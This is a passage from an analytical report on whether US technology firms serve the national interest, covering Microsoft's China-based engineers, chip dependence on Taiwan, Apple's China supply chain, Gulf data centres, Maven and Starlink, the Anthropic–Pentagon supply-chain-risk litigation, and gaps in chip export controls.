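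Three days after the first article, Microsoft said that engineers in China no longer supported the department's cloud. If it could remove them that quickly, it could probably have done so years earlier at a tolerable cost. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had planted anything in the code. ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to cancelled contracts.

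The department then changed its rules. Under the new ones, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025), cloud companies may use foreign staff only from non-adversarial countries. Escorts must understand the systems they work on, and logs must record who gave and who carried out each command. The annual defence law, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, went further on China. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), it bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's cloud even under American supervision. Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) instead describes the ban as covering people based in those countries, in which case it would not apply to a Chinese citizen working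 in Seattle.

Hegseth said Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. Microsoft stayed within the law, or close to it, while neglecting the national interest. ProPublica described an opening for espionage but no known theft. Microsoft also used a similar system in a cloud for civilian agencies, and ProPublica found that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used that cloud for its investigations and lawsuits.

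### Chips made in Taiwan

Bresnick left semiconductors out of the Taiwan study while acknowledging that they are among the most serious hazards. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design their own advanced chips but rely mainly on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Taiwan produces roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, this is a dependency. Beijing could exploit it by blockading Taiwan, even if it had no power over the American companies.

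Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su* summarises a February 2026 New York Times report on a classified briefing held in July 2023. The directors of the CIA and of national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China's military buildup suggested it could be ready to move against Taiwan by 2027. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told officials that he slept "with one eye open." But Apple and the other large companies did not substantially speed up their orders for American-made chips soon afterwards. Intel and Samsung, which were building plants in the United States, lost out on federal grants because they could not find enough customers.

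The companies had commercial reasons to wait. TSMC's first Arizona plant did not reach volume production until late 2024, and AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost the company 5 to 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. The warning was also about China's readiness to invade, not its intentions, so an executive could reasonably think an invasion unlikely.

But companies often insure themselves against unlikely disasters, and a 2022 study commissioned by the industry estimated that a severe disruption in Taiwan could cut American output by 11 percent. A company that pays extra for American chips bears the whole cost but shares the benefit of a safer supply with its competitors and the rest of the country. In Ding and Dafoe's theory, this kind of externality calls for government action.

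The firms have since pledged much more money to American plants. In April 2025 Nvidia said that it and its suppliers would build up to $500 billion of AI hardware in the United States over four years. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for chipmaking and packaging in Arizona (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, added a further $100 billion on 4 December, when Trump visited the site. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) puts the potential total at $365 billion, but formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give $265 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026).

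The investment followed federal grants, tariff threats and a boom in demand, so it is hard to attribute to the 2023 warning. The investment will also take years to reduce the danger much. TSMC aims to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona plant in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). It began making such chips in Taiwan in 2022 and has since moved on to a more advanced generation there. Some chips made in Arizona must still go to Taiwan for packaging, which connects them to memory and prepares them for use.

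TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is therefore doing the most to bring advanced chipmaking to America. In Arizona it looks a lot like Reich's Corporation B, the foreign-owned firm that does its skilled work in the United States, while its American customers look more like Corporation A.

### Apple's factories in China

Apple pays contractors, many of them Taiwanese, to run factories in China and has no assembly plants of its own there. In 2022 about 80 percent of its suppliers had facilities in the country, and more than 95 percent of iPhones, AirPods, Macs and iPads were assembled there, according to figures that Bresnick and colleagues collected. Disruption to those factories would threaten Apple's sales worldwide.

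There is some evidence that Beijing has already used this position. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2021 that Cook had signed a five-year agreement with the Chinese government in 2016, when regulators were putting pressure on Apple's business. Apple promised to help develop China's economy and technology through investment, purchases and training, which the site valued at $275 billion. The journalist Patrick McGee argues in *Apple in China* (2025) that Apple's engineers taught Chinese suppliers skills that the suppliers then used to make phones for Huawei and other Chinese brands. If so, Apple strengthened a rival country's industry while serving its own customers. It did so legally, at a time when American governments mostly encouraged trade with China.

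Apple says it manufactures in China because of its suppliers' skill and scale rather than low wages. Cook has said for years that China has far more tooling engineers than the United States to make the moulds and machinery for mass production. That gives a company good reason to stay in China and explains why leaving is slow.

Apple has nevertheless moved some production out of China. In May 2025, after Trump imposed new tariffs, Cook said that most iPhones sold in the United States that quarter would come from India, and nearly all iPads and Macs from Vietnam. China would still make the vast majority of products sold elsewhere. In August Apple promised to spend $600 billion in the United States over four years, a total that includes ordinary business costs as well as new factories.

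Apple's move to India was meant to reduce its dependence on China, but it still needed Chinese workers and machines, which left it exposed to China's influence. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Foxconn, Apple's largest assembler, had told more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians at its iPhone plants in India to go home. Chinese officials had earlier discouraged exports of equipment and skilled labour to India, but the reason for the recall was unclear.

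### Data centres in the Gulf

American companies are also putting AI data centers in the Persian Gulf states, where land and energy are plentiful and governments have money to invest. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project. G42, an AI company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, agreed to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. In Saudi Arabia the main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns.

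The American government set terms for who would run and use these sites. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not detail in its announcement.

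Microsoft runs its own data centres in the UAE and invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, under an agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

Supporters of these projects argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and might buy Chinese chips if they cannot get American ones. The argument is plausible, although in 2025 Huawei was struggling to make enough advanced chips for China alone. The security terms deal better with theft and diversion than with control by the host government. A data centre that runs a frontier model holds a copy of its weights, and the host government controls the land, the power supply and the local police. In a dispute with Washington, the UAE could threaten a data centre that an American developer needed. Because the UAE is an American partner, this would give a rival leverage only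 if the UAE moved closer to China.

### The case for staying in China

*US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (Balbontin 2026) sets out ITIF's argument that American operations in China serve the United States. American affiliates in China sold 70 percent of their 2023 output, worth $441 billion, to customers inside the country. Balbontin argues that if they left, Chinese companies would take those sales and use the extra scale to compete elsewhere. Companies also reinvest some of the revenue in research, learn about Chinese competitors firsthand and recruit Chinese scientists, some of whom later move to America. Chinese customers who use American technology may find it hard to switch.

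As Balbontin notes, the 70 percent figure leaves out contract manufacturing. Apple makes its phones that way, so the figure is weak evidence about the company with the most to lose. The share also varies by industry. American food producers in China sell 96 percent of their output there, compared with 65 percent for makers of computers and electronics and 52 percent for makers of electrical equipment. The argument that affiliates are in China to serve Chinese customers is therefore strongest for some of the least strategic products.

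The evidence on research is that companies with higher sales in China tend to spend more on it, but this may simply be because companies that do a lot of research have products that Chinese customers want. Affiliates of American companies more than doubled their research spending in China between 2014 and 2023, to nearly $7 billion. This gives American companies access to Chinese talent but also trains people who can leave for Chinese competitors. Balbontin admits that some American investment has helped to create such competitors.

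The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, goes further than Balbontin's concessions. It examined eleven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Intel, and concluded that their conduct in China conflicts with American security strategy and human rights policy. The two sides differ less on manufacturing. Balbontin wants Washington to encourage companies to move production out of China when it mainly serves other markets, as most of the production by Apple's contractors there does.

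Some companies are leaving China without being told to. Between 2022 and 2025, an average of more than a quarter of the companies surveyed by the American Chamber of Commerce in China were considering moving production or sourcing out of the country, or had begun to. Balbontin also says China's system aims to replace foreign companies with Chinese ones over time. If so, the benefits of staying may not last.

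### Which operations give a rival leverage

Operations in China give Beijing more leverage when the company could not replace them quickly and when losing them would hurt its business elsewhere. Both are true of Apple's assembly lines and Tesla's Shanghai factory. TSMC is just as hard to replace, but Beijing would find it difficult to use that dependence against one company, because a blockade would hit every buyer of Taiwanese chips, including Chinese ones. The dependence is therefore a danger in a war more than a tool for everyday pressure.

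Facilities that only serve Chinese customers give Beijing much less leverage. Microsoft's cloud in mainland China runs on separate infrastructure under a Chinese operator, and Apple keeps Chinese users' data in two data centres there, as Chinese law requires. If Beijing closed them, the companies would lose their Chinese customers but could still serve everyone else. Chinese users bear more of the risk, since their government can demand the data.

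Research laboratories fall in between. Their main asset is people, some of whom can move, and the Financial Times reported that Microsoft planned to transfer some of its Beijing researchers to Canada. Remote engineers like those Microsoft used for the Defense Department give a rival access to secrets, but they don't give it leverage, because the company can replace them quickly.

Booking profit in low-tax countries may cost the United States tax revenue, though it gives Beijing no leverage. In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service told Microsoft it owed $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how it had divided profits between countries. Microsoft said it would contest the claim.

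Beijing also has reasons to hold back, because if Apple, Tesla or Amazon left, Chinese workers would lose jobs and local suppliers would lose customers. The prospect of such losses did not protect the South Korean conglomerate Lotte, whose Chinese operations Beijing restricted in 2016 during a dispute over an American missile defence system in South Korea. But Lotte mattered much less to Chinese exports than Apple does. Delayed export permits or slow customs inspections are a more credible threat to Apple than factory closures, and are harder for Washington to identify as coercion.

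## When the firms cooperate with their government and when they refuse

Beijing's power over an American company depends on what the company keeps in China. Washington has power over the company's headquarters, executives and bank accounts, but American law limits what officials may demand. They can fairly easily compel a company to hand over information but can rarely compel it to build something, and they have to pay and agree on terms for most of what the military wants.

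### What the government can compel

A judge can order a company to turn over emails and files it stores for customers, and since the CLOUD Act of 2018 that includes data it keeps abroad. The FBI can demand basic subscriber records without a judge, using a national security letter. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners overseas. A special court approves the rules in advance, so officials don't need a warrant for each person. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of this power but complied after it lost in court and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

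Apple did better when the government wanted more than data. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, arguing that the tool would endanger its other customers. The FBI then found a contractor who could open the phone, and the Justice Department dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the government can make a company weaken its own product.

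The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the closest thing the US government has to a general power over industry. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The regulations allow a company to reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, so it is unclear whether the government can make a company sell without its usual conditions. In 1952, while the war was still going on, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

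Obeying such orders is weak evidence that a company serves the national interest, so its voluntary choices matter more.

### Paid work and help for Ukraine

The four companies that share the Pentagon's replacement for the JEDI cloud contract could receive up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office also awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That is a small amount for these companies, so they presumably also wanted influence, experience with military users and the Pentagon's endorsement. But they were still paid, and the digital escort case showed that a company can hold such contracts while neglecting the customer's security.

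Companies' help to Ukraine is better evidence because no American law required it and much of it was free. Amazon shipped storage devices into the region and copied government registries onto its cloud, out of reach of Russian missiles. Microsoft valued its own help at more than $400 million, including aid it had promised for 2023. Defending Ukrainian networks also taught the companies about Russian hacking and advertised their products, and they had little Russian business to lose.

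### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Machine-learning software would pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Google supplied some of the tools under a contract initially worth between $9 million and $15 million, according to press reports. Its sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

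In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, partly because of those principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

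General Joseph Dunford, then the top American military officer, told the Senate in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. His complaint was partly fair, because Google was running an AI centre in Beijing while it turned down work for the Pentagon, though its principles were public and applied to everyone.

Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. That December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. China was already a rival in 2018, so rivalry with China alone can't explain the change. Military AI had since become a much larger business, and Google's competitors had entered it. Google had lost little business by refusing military work, and it stopped refusing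 when it stood to lose more.

It also did the country little harm, because other contractors took over. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor, and its Maven Smart System grew from a video tool into a program for planning strikes.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven system combines intelligence from many sources in one program. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the American military relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into the system, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

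That day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare's article gives a death toll of more than 170, mostly students, while The Decoder cites an estimate of 120 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

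A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and blamed outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security, a national security law journal. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The analyst's note never reached the people planning the strike, partly because the military's systems did not share information.

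It is unclear what part AI played in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. The sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered tools. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

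Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether the software misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify mistakes already in the data. This is plausible, since Semafor describes Maven as cutting planning from hours or days to minutes, and comparing old and new satellite photographs would have revealed the school's separate entrance. But nobody has shown that the planners skipped the comparison because the software was fast. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

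Palantir and Anthropic gave their government a capability it wanted and used heavily. Whether this served the country depended on target data that others maintained and decisions that others made, so we cannot conclude from cooperation alone that a company serves the national interest.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine within days of the 2022 invasion, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on it. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage extended to Russian-occupied Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned off existing coverage, then corrected the account. Musk later said he would have activated the service if the U.S. president had ordered it.

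Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to its sources, Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, one executive withdrew a service in the middle of an operation from an army that the United States was arming.

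Neither decision defied an American order. Musk had this discretion because Washington had let an ally come to depend on a private service before signing a full contract for it. The Pentagon signed one in 2023, which gave it more say over the terms. SpaceX has also used its control to help Ukraine, working with the Ukrainian government in early 2026 to block Russian forces from using Starlink terminals.

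### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Defense Department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

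Anthropic defended its limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It limited surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military operations. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. That would work poorly in combat. According to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal,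 or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should set the limits.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act because the company was essential to national security. He also said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable."

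Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war on Iran began a day later, while Maven was still using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

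In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
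| Was Anthropic a risk? | No evidence that it would sabotage Claude | Yes, because it controls how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down, along with the wider bans | Upheld by two votes to one |

Lin found the government's security case weak. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin also said that the department was free to choose another supplier. In April, while the dispute continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

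The appeals court considered what Anthropic might do to later versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber." It needs new models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The majority assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive. The worry about updates is reasonable, but it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

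The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording does not explain. The majority's account fits the timing of the ultimatum, which was about a contract term. Lin's account better fits the scale of the response, since a department that only wanted different terms could have changed suppliers without forbidding its contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

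Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next AI supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the other side, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

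The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials had already planned to finish moving classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling still prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

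### The government as shareholder

When a government cannot compel a company, it can buy part of it. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to Chinese companies. Two weeks later Trump announced that the United States would take about 10 percent of Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, using $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.

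The stake gives Washington less control than its size suggests. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim or share profits from $2.2 billion in earlier grants. The term that best protects the national interest is a warrant that lets the government buy another 5 percent at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. That should make Intel less willing to sell the only American-owned business trying to make the most advanced processors.

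The government has since extended the approach to a much smaller company. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in return for shares. xLight's executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, is a former head of Intel.

Government ownership gives taxpayers a share of the profits, but it can also harm the company and its competitors. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76 percent of its revenue in 2024. A government that owns part of one supplier also has a financial reason to judge rival suppliers harshly. Courts defer considerably to officials on security matters, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, so such a bias would be hard to detect.

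### What a refusal shows

Under Ding and Dafoe's definition, "strategic asset" describes a technology, not the company that owns it, so a company's refusal to cooperate with its government does not show that its technology isn't strategic. Anthropic's refusal did not make Claude any less important, and Hegseth treated Claude as something the military needed when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

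A refusal counts against the link premise. The military could use Anthropic's lead in AI only on terms Anthropic accepted, so at least part of that lead was not automatically the country's. How much that matters depends on how easily the government can replace the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon planned to move its classified work elsewhere within about seven months. The Pentagon had no comparable replacement for SpaceX's Starlink. In June 2025, after Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts, Musk said the company would begin retiring the Dragon spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down within hours. SpaceX cooperates with the Pentagon far more than Anthropic does, but a refusal by SpaceX would do more damage.

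On the opposite view, a company can serve the nation by refusing a particular government. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. These supporters chose to take part, so they don't represent military or industry opinion, but they show that some people with long service did not regard the refusal as disloyal.

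Anthropic knew about the threatened ban when it refused, and later estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It also gained publicity, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. Even so, Anthropic took a much larger risk than Google did over Maven. That is good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but it doesn't show that the company was right about the national interest.

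The two limits need separate judgements. A supplier often knows better than its customer when a product will fail, and a company that says its model is not ready for lethal autonomous warfare is giving the military useful information. The Pentagon could check the claim by testing Claude and its competitors in realistic exercises. The objection to surveillance is about what the law should allow, which a company has no special authority to decide. But a company that declines to sell for that purpose does not decide the question for the country, because the government can buy elsewhere. Even Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business.

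Anthropic was right that the law leaves gaps. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a detailed picture of someone's life. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

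## How well the firms comply with export controls

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because a supplier is usually free to decline a sale. Export controls forbid sales that a company wants to make, so they show how it behaves when its income conflicts with its government's security policy. But the controls also permit much that defeats their purpose. For example, a company can comply with them while its chips train a rival country's models.

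### How the controls on chips work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a license mainly by their processing power. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. Some less powerful chips also need one if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to match a large one.

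The controls cover certain buyers as well as certain places. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rules of October 2022, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license even for chips delivered elsewhere. Officials normally presume they will deny a license. The main exception is the H200, which they now consider case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), sellers may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as to customers in the United States, and the final buyer must prevent unauthorized remote access.

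BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that need a license for almost any American product. The notices in the Federal Register (2025) give the reasons for listing, such as helping China's military, and usually say that officials will presume against granting a license. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name, so in September 2025 BIS extended the list to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Within weeks it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

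For everything else, the law relies on what the seller knows. A company may not ship a chip if it knows that the buyer will pass it to a forbidden user, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, such as a customer with little or no business background. A seller who sees a red flag must investigate before shipping, but otherwise may generally take the customer's word. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, while a criminal conviction requires proof that the seller broke the rules wilfully.

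TSMC and other factories that make chips to other companies' designs face a stricter standard than Nvidia, which could trust its customers until it saw a reason not to. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that the most advanced chips are controlled unless the factory can show otherwise. BIS adopted the rule after researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product. The processor had apparently been ordered through another Chinese company.

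### Three ways round the limits

Redesigning a chip to fall below a threshold is lawful. The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 but cut the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 did the same for the H100. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model beneath R1, on 2,048 H800s, so a chip designed to comply with the controls helped produce the model that American companies then cited as a reason for lighter regulation. After BIS dropped the connection test in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the new controls started.

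Any exporter might have done the same, but a company that treated its country's security as its own aim would have considered the purpose of the limit. The government wanted to slow the training of large models in China, where a very good one was trained on 2,048 H800s.

Diversion is unlawful. Typically, a company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand buys servers for its own use, then sends them on to China with new labels and false paperwork. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, agreed to rent 32 servers containing B300 chips in China, where Nvidia may not sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents. Renting the servers would not in itself show who smuggled them in.

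Remote access means renting chips over a network from a data centre abroad, and until November 2026 it was mostly lawful. American law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers, as Hess noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026). The main exception was sellers who knew the work would support weapons or military intelligence. Chinese developers could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy in China. The New York Times reported, for instance, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

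Lawful renting can be hard to distinguish from an export violation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of export rules. Buying the servers would plainly break those rules, but it is less clear that using someone else's servers in Thailand did.

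### The remote-access rule

BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, which works out at about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains several provisions that make the limit harder to dodge:

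- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large Chinese customer between several sites.
- The rule applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, even if it bought them from someone else.
- Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

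The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips might be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Previously, a company could ship to those five countries without a license unless it knew that the buyer had a Chinese owner or that the chips were going to a forbidden destination.

The rule has two weaknesses. An exporter needs a license only if it has knowledge of the Chinese customers, and a data-centre operator that wants the chips has an incentive not to disclose them. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so BIS might struggle to punish past deals. The rule also loosened some controls by formally removing most of the Biden administration's three-tier system, including its controls on the weights of some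 AI models, which Anthropic had wanted to keep.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and the statement suggests that the Commerce Department was not the one pushing for it.

The announcement quickly affected Chinese developers. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre that week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The article also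 reported that the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, could slip into 2027.

The estimate is a forecast from unnamed people, and a longer gap between releases does not necessarily mean a longer lag behind American models. Z.AI was also delayed because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Still, if Moonshot's estimate is even roughly right, one of China's best developers owed much of its speed to rented American chips. The companies that supplied those chips mostly acted within the law. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against the link premise than many smuggling cases are, because American products could help a Chinese competitor keep up without anyone breaking a rule.

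### Nvidia and Megaspeed

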